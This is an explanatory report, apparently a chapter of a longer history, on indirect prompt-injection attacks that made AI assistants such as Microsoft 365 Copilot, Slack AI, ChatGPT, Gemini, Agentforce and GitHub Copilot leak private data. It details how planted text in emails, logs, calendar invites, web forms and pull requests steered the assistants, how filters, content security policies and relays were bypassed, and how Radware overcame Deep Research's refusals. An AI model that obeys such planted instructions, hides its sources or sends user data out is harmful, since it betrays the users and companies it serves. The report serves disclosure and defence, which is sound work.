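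The researchers concluded that images were a stronger means of attack than text because an automated search for effective strings of tokens never produced a leak. But the strings it found were mostly nonsense, and an attacker could write an ordinary sentence instead. In another test, the researchers tried to convince the model that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. A plain written instruction worked on all 20 questions, while the best image worked on 85% of them. When each pixel could change by at most 8 on a 255-point scale, the images worked on 5%.

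Adding random noise to the images or compressing them as JPEG files weakened some of the attacks that produced the fixed sentence. The patches that could appear anywhere withstood heavy noise and compression, although the researchers had not designed them to. The researchers also did not expect better training to fix the problem quickly. On a standard test of image classifiers under attack, also with a limit of 8, the best accuracy rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

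### Why the images did not carry over to closed models

Computing these attacks requires the model's weights. Attackers could download LLaVA's, but OpenAI and Google did not release the weights of GPT-4V and Bard. To target a closed model, an attacker had to compute the image on an open one and hope that it transferred, meaning that it also worked on the closed one.

Early attempts to make an image computed on one model work on another failed. Bailey and colleagues computed images on LLaVA-13B that made it output a fixed sentence, then tried them on BLIP-2. They also tried the reverse, and neither direction ever succeeded. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked on those two models 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell somewhat during the search, so the researchers thought that using more models might help.

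Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to test whether images computed for some models also work on others. The images were meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, not leak data, but both attacks rely on the same kind of calculation. The images always worked on the models they were computed for, even on eight at once, but almost never on any other, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model.

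Schaeffer and colleagues found that images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models differed slightly in their training data, an image computed on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. Attacking eight close relatives of a model at once worked almost as well as attacking the model itself, but outsiders rarely have that many relatives of a commercial model. The researchers said only that they had failed to find images that transferred more widely, not that none existed.

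Other researchers had already used altered images against closed chatbots, but only to make them misdescribe pictures. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed images on open models that made Bard describe a picture wrongly 22% of the time. The same approach worked 26% of the time on Bing Chat and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and a later version of the paper added 45% for GPT-4V. Bailey and colleagues explained the difference by what the attacker has to change. Dong and colleagues changed what the model took the picture to show, which depends on the picture's vectors. A hidden instruction also has to control what the language model does with those vectors, and language models differ a great deal.

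In 2023 and 2024, readable text was a better way than computed images to get data from a commercial assistant. It required no model weights and no computing, and it worked best on the closed models that read text well. Computed images mainly endangered products built on open models, and Bailey and colleagues expected many more such products. Later work made altered images more effective against closed models. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) hid barely visible instructions in images that worked on several closed models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ten leading commercial models misread an image 77.1% of the time on average.

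## 2024–June 2025: Workplace assistants and the EchoLeak attack

Most of the thefts that researchers demonstrated in 2023 reached only limited data, such as the current conversation or the text of an open web page. Companies then connected assistants to their own mail, chat and files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test, can search an employee's mailbox, stored documents, internal websites and chat history. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Slack, a workplace chat service, added Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's messages.

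Anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text could now sit in the same searchable store as the company's secrets.

### Slack AI

Every member of a company's Slack workspace can read its public channels, while only invited members can read a private one. When Slack AI answered a question, it searched both, including public channels the user had never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes how an attacker could exploit this.

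In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key, a password that one program uses to log in to another, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel and invites nobody. There he posts a message instructing the assistant to answer any request for the key with an error notice and a link for logging in again, with the key attached to the link's address. When the developer asks Slack AI for her key, the search returns both her note and the attacker's message, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. If she clicks the link, her browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

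The attacker never sees the private channel and doesn't need to know the key. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the developer's note. In a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, it did cite the attacker's message, so PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August, the day Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files. After that change, an attacker might not need an account, since an employee could upload a PDF without knowing it contained hidden instructions. PromptArmor thought this would very likely work, but it had run its tests before the change.

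Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, and that searching public channels was "intended behavior". Public channels were searchable by design, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a public message could control what happened to a private one. PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack deployed a patch within hours. Slack (2024) described the flaw as one that let someone with an existing account phish for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and it did not explain what the patch changed.

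### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024

Four days later Johann Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with text planted in an email or a shared document. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how, when the user asked about that text, Copilot followed an instruction in it and searched for other messages without asking the user. In the demonstrations it found sales figures and one-time Slack login codes.

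Rehberger could choose what Copilot looked for in this unrequested search. That gave the attacker more control than in the Slack attack, where a secret could leak only if the user's own question brought it into the prompt.

Microsoft had already stopped Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites, so Rehberger used a link. Copilot added the stolen text to the link's address in invisible characters. The link looked harmless, and clicking it sent the text to Rehberger's server.

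In January 2024, Rehberger reported only the hidden characters, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. In February he sent the complete attack, and Microsoft opened a case within three days. He had planned to disclose the attack at a conference in April, but waited after Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. By July the attack no longer worked. Microsoft did not answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but planted instructions could still reach the model.

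At the Black Hat security conference that August, Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, demonstrated five ways to manipulate Copilot. Fortune (2024) reported that all five used Copilot as Microsoft intended. Zenity Labs (2024) claimed that an attacker needed to send only one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, which the victim did not have to open. According to Zenity, Microsoft's security products did not detect the attack as of 11 August.

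In one of Zenity's demonstrations, Copilot searched for sensitive data and leaked it through Bing, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024). In another, Copilot gave false banking details while still citing the genuine files. Willison (2024), writing under the same title, noted that one data theft began when the user asked Copilot to summarise the attacker's email.

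### Instructions that stay in ChatGPT's memory

In the Slack and Copilot attacks, the planted text affected only the answers for which the assistant retrieved it. An attack through ChatGPT's memory feature could last longer, because the feature saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. OpenAI introduced the feature in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users in September, as The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported.

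In May, Rehberger reported that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save a false memory of the attacker's choosing. OpenAI closed the report, calling it a model safety issue and not a security concern. In June he followed up with a complete data theft, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted memory made ChatGPT send everything the user typed, and its own replies, to his server. This continued in new chats because ChatGPT loaded the memory there too.

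Rehberger made planted text persist in this way in the ChatGPT app for macOS, a product with real users. Greshake and colleagues had done so only in an application they had built themselves.

The data left through an image that could be invisible to the user. OpenAI had begun checking image addresses in December 2023, but the check ran on the user's device and had to be built into each version of ChatGPT. The web version had it, but the iPhone app and the macOS and Android apps released in 2024 did not. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by blocking this way of sending data out. A web page could still plant a memory, so Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly.

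### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months working out from the outside how Microsoft 365 Copilot operated, according to the company's co-founder Adir Gruss, quoted in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The company's research team, Aim Labs, found an attack that it named EchoLeak. The main account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written by the team's head. Reddy and Gujral later analysed the attack from public material, without reproducing it.

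The attacker is outside the company, has no account there and cannot ask Copilot anything. He can only email an employee. The email contains plain text and no malware, so an ordinary mail filter is unlikely to block it. The employee occasionally uses Copilot in her normal work, and Copilot can read whatever she can read. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer it displayed.

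In an invented example, a personnel officer has spent the morning asking Copilot about a confidential plan to close her company's workshop in Graz on 30 September. In the same conversation, she asks how much notice staff must give before parental leave. Her mailbox contains a long email from a stranger that resembles a staff handbook. Copilot retrieves the part about leave, which includes an instruction to the reader to pick out the most sensitive information at hand and add it to the web address of an image. Copilot answers her question and includes the image in its reply. Her browser then requests the image from the attacker's server, and the request contains the workshop's closing date.

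The attacker didn't need to know about the plan to close a workshop, because he relied on the model to pick out what was sensitive.

### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

The officer's question has to bring up the attacker's email, or nothing happens. Many assistants search by meaning. The search software turns the question and each stored passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

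similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. An email about one subject has one vector, so the assistant will find it only for questions on that subject.

Ravia assumed for the sake of explanation that Copilot searches in this way, although Microsoft had not published the details. Search software usually cuts a long text into passages and gives each its own vector. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering several subjects that office workers commonly ask about, and repeated the instructions under each. In its test, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, but Ravia did not say how often.

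The victim therefore did have to do something. In Aim's video, she asks Copilot about a subject that the attacker's email mentions, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* points out. Goldman's article gives the impression that Copilot reads mail in the background and acts on it by itself, but Ravia's account does not go that far.

### Four safeguards and what each assumed

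Microsoft had protected Copilot at several points, and the email had to get past all of them.

The first safeguard was an injection classifier, which checked incoming text for planted instructions before the model read it. Microsoft has not published how the classifier identified them, but the email that got through suggests that it looked for text that addressed an AI assistant or told it to disregard its rules. Aim's email never mentioned AI or Copilot. It phrased its instructions as requests to the employee, much as a colleague might ask her to check some figures, and the model followed them anyway.

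A stricter classifier would not easily have solved this. Office mail is full of requests to the recipient, so a filter that blocked them all would make the assistant useless for reading mail. Ravia also blamed a shortage of realistic training examples, since planted instructions can cover any subject in any tone or language. He considered detection difficult, "though not completely unattainable".

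Next, Microsoft's software searched Copilot's answer for links to outside sites and deleted them before the user could click. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, which has more than one way to write a link, and the filter detected only the most common one. The chat window displayed the others as working links. Using one of these, Aim Labs could already steal data if the victim clicked it.

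Microsoft's filter also deleted images with outside addresses, but it again missed a less common notation that the chat window accepted. The user therefore didn't have to click anything, because a browser requests images as soon as it displays an answer.

The last safeguard was a content security policy like the one Microsoft had given Bing Chat. The browser enforced it by checking the site name in the picture's address against a list of approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. The check protected data only if anything sent to an approved site stayed there.

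Bing Chat's policy had listed four addresses. The one that Ravia reproduced for Copilot had 29 different entries, and 11 of them covered every site under a shared name, such as all SharePoint sites. SharePoint is Microsoft's service for company websites, and any customer, including an attacker, can create a site there. Aim Labs found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address on request, but it worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a similar function in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, and this one required no action from the victim.

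When Teams shows a preview of a link, its server fetches the picture from the outside address so that the user's browser doesn't have to. Aim Labs had Copilot write a picture address that pointed to this preview service and contained the attacker's address, with the stolen data attached. The browser allowed the request because it went to an approved Microsoft site. The Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, using the address that contained the data.

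Three of these four failures were ordinary software mistakes, which a programmer can fix by making a filter recognize every form of link or by removing a careless entry from a list. The classifier's failure was harder to fix because nothing in the email's wording reliably distinguished it from legitimate mail. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points but that "AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big."

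Having four safeguards also helped less than it might seem. If each had stopped nine attacks in ten at random, only one in 10,000 would have got past all four. But Aim Labs could work on the safeguards one at a time, learning from each failed attempt what to try next, and then combine the ways past them in a single email.

### Trusted services as relays

The Teams preview service acted as a relay, a service on an approved site that passes data to someone who should not have it. Google had the same problem two years earlier. In September 2023 its chatbot Bard became able to read users' documents and email. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger used a shared document to make Bard load an image whose web address contained part of the conversation. Google's content security policy blocked his server but allowed every site under google.com. Google also lets anyone publish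 small programs that run there, so he wrote one that copied whatever it received into his own document.

In Rehberger's attack, the data stayed on Google's servers until he read it, whereas Teams forwarded the data to an outside machine. A list of approved sites stops neither attack, because the first request in both goes to a site on the list.

Large companies are prone to this mistake because approving their own sites seems safe. Each decision may be reasonable by itself. The people who built link previews had no reason to think about Copilot's image policy, and whoever approved the Teams sites may not have known what every function on them did. To judge whether a site is safe to approve, a security team has to know everything an outsider can make it do.

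Narrower lists help, particularly if they leave out sites where customers can publish their own material. Reddy and Gujral also suggest sending all images through a relay that the product's maker controls. The maker's software would add a time-limited signature to each approved address, and the relay would refuse any address without a valid one. They expect this measure and a strict content security policy to be enough by themselves to stop images from leaking data, but they do not expect the same of marking outside text as untrusted. These are predictions. Their table of defences refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

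They also propose that Copilot should answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. EchoLeak would then have failed at the first stage, because a question about parental leave would not have retrieved a stranger's email. But the assistant would also miss useful mail from customers and suppliers.

### Hiding the email from the victim

Copilot cites its sources, which could have led the personnel officer to a strange email about leave. To prevent this, Aim Labs asked in the email that the recipient never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot followed the request and did not cite the email.

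The officer would have seen a correct answer and perhaps a picture that failed to load. Reddy and Gujral compare the effect to a broken image, which gives a user little cause for alarm. In the Slack attack the missing citation was apparently luck. The EchoLeak attacker could tell the model to omit the citation, because the same model that read the attacker's text also wrote the list of sources. If the search software had compiled the list from what it retrieved, the list would not have depended on the model's output.

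### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia classed EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection but thought the category too broad to help defenders. He proposed a narrower term, LLM scope violation, for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its prompt without the user's explicit consent. In the invented case, the email came from outside the company, so it should not be able to make the assistant use the internal Graz plan.

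He drew the idea from the principle of least privilege, an older rule that each program should have only the access it needs. An email from a stranger should have very little access, but once a model reads it, the email can gain the model's access to everything else in the prompt. This is the old confused deputy problem, which David C later used to explain prompt injection.

Ravia justified the new name by pointing to the history of buffer overflows, attacks that write more data into part of a program's memory than that part can hold. Once engineers had singled out one kind, the stack overflow, they could design a specific defence against it. Similarly, a defence against scope violations could ignore an email's tone and look only for references to information outside the email. Aim Security sells guardrails based on this research, so it had a commercial reason to define the problem this way.

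In a commentary on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) wrote that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term, because prompt injection has always exploited a model's inability to consider where its text came from.

Willison is right about the cause. The term is more useful for describing what a defence should prevent, but applying it depends on whether the user consented, which is hard for software to determine. If the officer asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the internal budget, she wants it to combine outside text with private data. A defence has to distinguish her request from the attacker's, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens. Gruss made a similar point when he told Goldman that the basic design flaw was mixing trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process".

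### Repair and severity

Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim withheld its findings until the repair was complete, and the public disclosure came on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair. He said this was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

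Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix.

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Its record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes scores on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale from Microsoft (9.3, critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database (7.5, high). Both rate the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, without an account or any action by the victim. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft's score also includes a small risk that an attacker could alter data, which the database's score does not.

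Nobody has reported a theft by this method. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the issue before any customer was affected, and Aim knew of no victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. Microsoft was in the best position to check, and outsiders have to rely on its statement. Victims may not have noticed an attack, because they would still have received a correct answer with no mention of the email.

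### Was it the first?

Ravia called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral called it the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", and described earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

| Attack | What the victim did | Exit route | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Opened a page with planted text and chatted with the assistant | Image that loaded by itself | The page and the conversation |
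| Google Bard, 2023 | Brought a shared document into the chat | Image that loaded by itself, through a Google relay | The conversation |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Asked about a secret and clicked a link | Link | Messages in private channels |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 (Rehberger) | Asked about the planted email or document and clicked a link | Link | Other emails and documents |
| ChatGPT for macOS, 2024 | Had ChatGPT read a planted page or document once | Image that loaded by itself | All later conversations |
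| EchoLeak, 2025 | Asked about a subject that the planted email covered | Image that loaded by itself, through a Microsoft relay | Anything in the prompt |

The broad claim by Reddy and Gujral doesn't hold, because researchers had already got data out of Bing Chat, Bard and ChatGPT, all in public use, without anyone clicking a link. Nobody had confirmed a criminal theft by these methods, but nobody has confirmed one by EchoLeak either. Willison, who had been collecting such cases, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Rehberger had also already used an approved service as a relay in his attack on Bard.

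Ravia explained the claim more narrowly. He wrote that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or strongly limited what could leak. EchoLeak arrived in an unsolicited email, and an ordinary question about something else was enough to trigger it. None of the earlier attacks in the table combined this with a way to send data out without a click.

Zenity's work from August 2024 is the strongest challenge to EchoLeak's claim to be first. Zenity had already claimed that a single unopened email could take over Copilot, and had demonstrated data theft. The theft that Willison described began when the victim asked Copilot to summarise the attacker's email, which is the kind of help that Ravia's definition excludes. If Zenity's other attacks needed no such request, EchoLeak's claim would depend on little more than how thoroughly Aim Labs documented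 it.

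## Second half of 2025: Logs, calendars, web forms and code repositories as entry points

EchoLeak arrived by email, an obvious way for strangers to send text to a company. Companies also store text from strangers in less obvious places, such as server logs, calendars and sales databases. Between May and October 2025, security companies and academics described attacks that began in each of these. The attackers needed only a field that outsiders could fill in and an assistant that read it.

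### Server logs

A server log records who connected, which pages they requested and what went wrong. Administrators read logs to find faults. The company's own servers write the logs, but much of the text comes from visitors. When a browser requests a page, it also sends a short description of itself, called the User-Agent, which servers commonly copy into the log. The visitor's software fills in that field, so a visitor can put anything there, including a paragraph of instructions.

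A person who found such a paragraph in a log would probably think it odd and move on. In 2024 the security company Tenable tested what an assistant would do with it. Gemini Cloud Assist helps customers of Google's cloud service make sense of their logs, and Tenable noticed that it read the raw entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes the test:

1. Tenable sent a web request to a small program that a mock victim was running on Google's cloud. The User-Agent field contained planted instructions. Tenable did not need an account or a password.
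2. Google's logging service recorded the request, along with the instructions.
3. The mock victim opened the log and pressed a button that asks Gemini to explain an entry.
4. Gemini followed the instructions and put a phishing link in its explanation, which could have led the victim to a fake login page.

The model received the log entry as a structured record, with brackets marking where each part began and ended. Tenable's text imitated the end of the record so that the model would not treat what followed as log data. Brian Mastenbrook had used a similar method to get past Riley Goodside's quotation marks in 2022.

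Any question that led Gemini to read the logs, such as why an app was failing for some users, could bring up the poisoned entry without the victim selecting it. The planted text was easy to miss because the screen showed a shortened version of what Gemini had read, and the victim had to open a section of further details to see the rest.

An attacker could also use this method without targeting a particular victim. Tenable listed ten Google Cloud services that can face the public internet and noted that someone could send the same text to all of them, then wait for administrators to ask questions.

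Tenable demonstrated phishing here, but not data theft. Cloud Assist could query a customer's inventory of cloud resources, and Tenable said it "should be possible" for planted text to make the assistant look for publicly exposed resources or badly set permissions and write the results into a link. This would give an intruder a list of the company's weak points, which is arguably more valuable to them than most documents.

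Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Web addresses in log summaries now appear as plain text instead of clickable links. According to Tenable, the fix changed only how Google displays the answer. Tenable attacked its own test account and reported no real victims.

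Tenable also planted instructions in a person's search history. A malicious web page made the visitor's browser start Google searches containing the instructions, then cancelled each one before the page changed. Google still recorded the searches as the visitor's own. When the visitor next used a Gemini feature that personalised answers from search history, Gemini followed the instructions and offered a link containing the visitor's location and other saved details. The data leaked only if the visitor clicked the link. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

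### Calendar invitations

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them a meeting invitation. Google Calendar lets the recipient choose whether invitations appear straight away, only if the sender is known, or only after the recipient responds. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the title of an invitation and then asked Google's Gemini assistants about upcoming events. They assumed, without checking, that most people keep the default setting.

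Google had tried to guard against such attacks by letting only the main model, which plans the work, start the separate agents for the calendar, email, home appliances and so on. But the calendar agent passes its results back to the main model, including the title of the attacker's meeting. The attacker had written an instruction in that title for Gemini to carry out only after the user typed a word such as "thanks". When the user read the list of meetings and thanked the assistant, Gemini carried out the instruction as if it were answering the user.

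To steal data, the researchers sent two calendar invitations. One made Gemini add the names of the user's events to a web address in its reply. The other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The phone's browser opened the page, and the researchers' server received the titles of six meetings. In a similar test with a planted email, the server received the subject line of another message. Both attacks worked only on Android phones, where Gemini could start other apps. A content security policy doesn't prevent them because it doesn't control which pages a phone opens.

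The same technique opened the windows in a flat, switched on a boiler and started a Zoom call that filmed the user. The researchers rated 10 of their 14 scenarios as high risk or worse on a scale adapted from the car industry, though these ratings are their own informed opinion. They called their method a "1/2-click" attack because people ask about their meetings several times a day anyway. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that asking about the calendar does not always trigger the Zoom attack.

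The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and published them in August. By then, Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for planted instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. They ran every test on their own accounts and described no attacks on other people.

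### Web forms

Many company websites have a form where visitors can ask a salesperson to contact them. Salesforce, which sells customer databases, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that copies each submission into the database as a "lead", or possible customer. Its Agentforce product lets employees ask an AI agent about those leads. Noma Security found that a stranger could use the form to take data from the database, and named the attack ForcedLeak.

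*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's full report on a security forum. Noma first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that the agent would handle requests unrelated to sales. Noma then looked for a field with enough room and found that the description field allowed 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields allowed only 40 to 80.

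The planted text stayed in the database until an employee made a routine request for the agent to check a lead and answer the person's questions. The agent treated the planted instructions as some of those questions. It looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads and put them in the web address of a picture it added to its reply. According to Noma, the database could also hold sales plans, internal messages and years of customer history.

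Salesforce's content security policy required the picture to come from an approved site, and its list contained 22 site names or groups of sites. Salesforce owned one of those names when it was added, but the registration had since lapsed, and Noma bought the name for $5. EchoLeak, by contrast, had passed data through a site that Microsoft still ran. A company that keeps such a list has to keep paying for every name on it or remove the name.

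Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain name and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began letting its agents send data only to a list of trusted addresses. Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it was not relying on the model to refuse malicious instructions. Noma, which rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions but reported no thefts.

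Itay Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack and that more would follow in other popular agents. His company sells protection against such attacks, but his prediction has been right so far.

### Code repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in folders called repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (report a problem) or a pull request (propose a change) in a public repository. Programmers want assistants to read both, since handling them is a large part of their work.

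GitHub also publishes a connector that lets an AI agent use a programmer's account. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for linking models to outside tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, describes an attack on a programmer who has one public repository and several private ones:

- The attacker opens an issue in the public repository, with instructions in its text.
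- The programmer asks the agent to look at the open issues.
- The agent reads the planted issue, then reads the private repositories, which the programmer's account can open.
- It writes what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where anybody can read it.

In Invariant's demonstration, the agent revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attacker only had to visit a public GitHub page to read them, so no data went to a suspicious address. Willison observed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the GitHub connector met all three conditions for theft by itself.

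Invariant used Anthropic's Claude Desktop application with the Claude 4 Opus model. By default, the application asks the user to approve each use of a tool, so an attentive user could have stopped the theft. Invariant said that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching, but it gave no figures.

GitHub could not simply repair its connector, because the connector had done what the user's account permitted. DevClass reported in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that the problem had no obvious fix. Invariant recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, or limiting it to one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such rules. The second rule would stop this theft whatever instructions the planted text contained, but it would also prevent a programmer from having the agent compare two projects. Maple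 wrote in *The Dark Side of “Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that nobody knew of an active attack of this kind.

#### CamoLeak

The second GitHub case involved a different product, Copilot Chat, which answers programmers' questions on GitHub's website. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found the flaw in June 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that GitHub lets people put hidden comments in the description of a pull request. The repository's owner gets the usual notification, but the page does not show the comment. When any user opened the page and asked Copilot for an explanation, Copilot read the hidden comment too.

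Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, so the planted comment could direct it to that person's private repositories. Mayraz obtained the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's code for a cloud password and send out the result.

Getting the data out was the hard part, because GitHub's content security policy allowed pictures only from GitHub's own sites. GitHub displays outside pictures through a relay called Camo, which fetches them. GitHub gives each outside picture a new address with a cryptographic signature, and Camo refuses any address without a valid one. An assistant cannot produce the signature, so it cannot attach stolen text to an address and have Camo fetch it.

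Mayraz got round this by having GitHub sign the addresses beforehand. He prepared a tiny transparent picture for each letter and symbol, and put the list of signed addresses in the hidden comment. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of invisible pictures. The victim's browser requested them through Camo, which fetched them from Mayraz's server, and he read the text from the order of the requests.

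GitHub already had the signed relay and strict content security policy that Reddy and Gujral proposed after EchoLeak, and they did not stop this attack. The signatures proved only that GitHub had processed an address, which it would do for anyone who asked. The time limit that Reddy and Gujral suggested would help, since signatures planted in a comment would soon expire, but an attacker can still encode a message in any set of pictures they can choose among.

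GitHub told Legit Security that it had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025 by no longer displaying any pictures in Copilot Chat. This is slightly less convenient for users, but it leaves attackers no list or signature to get around. *CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025) reported the case on 10 October, with a severity of 9.6. Mayraz's account covers only his own tests.

### ShadowLeak: theft from the provider's own servers

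CamoLeak and ForcedLeak required the victim's browser to load a picture. The security company Radware removed that step in an attack on Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can give it access to their Gmail account and the web at the same time.

The attack in Radware's technical report *ShadowLeak* begins with an email about a staff restructuring. The email contains instructions that formatting can hide, for instance as white text on a white background. Later the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine message from the personnel department that contains the employee's name and address. It then opens the attacker's web page, which the attacker's email describes as a staff directory, with the employee's name and address added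 to the URL.

Radware needed several attempts to get this far. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal details to an outside address, and refused again when the email claimed that the user had asked for it. Even when the model went along with the story, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. Radware learned from the agent's displayed reasoning which steps the agent resisted. The final email told the agent to keep trying and to encode the details, supposedly to protect them. Radware thinks the encoding worked because the software that checked outgoing requests received a meaningless string instead of a name.

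Radware claims a 100% success rate for this version but doesn't give the number of tests. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory for companies, says that a simple instruction with a plain address worked about half the time. Both figures come from emails that Radware had tuned against one product. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed the fix on 3 September. Radware ran its tests on a mailbox prepared for the purpose and reported no victims.

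#### What a company can see

A company can look for data theft by monitoring its employees' browsers, running security software on their computers and inspecting traffic at the gateway between its network and the internet. In EchoLeak, at least one request passed through these points, although it went to an approved Microsoft site. In ShadowLeak, the agent sent the stolen name and address to the attacker from OpenAI's servers. The employee's computer sent ChatGPT a question and received a report, but the stolen data did not leave through it.

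So a company that monitored only its own traffic would have seen no sign of the attack, and could not have concluded from this that its data was safe. Neither blocking the attacker's site on the office network nor setting a content security policy would have helped, since no browser made the request. Radware also found that ChatGPT restricted the sites from which it displayed pictures but had no comparable restriction on the pages that the agent could open.

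Google had a similar gap. It had already restricted pictures and links in Gemini's answers, but Tenable got Gemini's browsing tool to send the user's saved information to Tenable's server by fetching a page whose address contained it. Google has since blocked this. The developers of both products had paid more attention to what the assistant displayed than to what it fetched.

Only the provider can stop or record such a request, so the customer has to act earlier, by deciding what to connect. An agent that can read the mailbox but cannot browse the web cannot leak data this way. Radware recommends separate accounts for reading and for acting, a log of every action the agent takes, and contracts that require suppliers to test for prompt injection. It also suggests removing hidden text from emails before the assistant reads them. This would not remove instructions written in visible text, and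 Radware concedes that it is much less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expected it to work through the other sources that Deep Research can read, including shared files, calendars, Teams messages and GitHub. The table lists the routes that researchers demonstrated in 2025 and marks the one theft that Tenable proposed but did not demonstrate.

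| Entry point | Private data | Exit route |
|---|---|---|
| Server log (Gemini Cloud Assist) | Inventory of cloud resources (proposed only) | Link in the log summary |
| Search history (Gemini) | Location and saved details | Link that the user clicks |
| Calendar invitation (Gemini on Android) | Titles of six meetings | Web page that the phone opens |
| Web form (Salesforce Agentforce) | Email addresses of possible customers | Picture from an expired but approved site |
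| Public issue (GitHub connector) | Contents of private repositories | Public pull request |
| Hidden comment (GitHub Copilot Chat) | Private code and security reports | Pictures fetched by GitHub's relay |
| Email (ChatGPT Deep Research) | An employee's name and address | Web request from OpenAI's servers |

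## From August 2025: Image attacks on products in use

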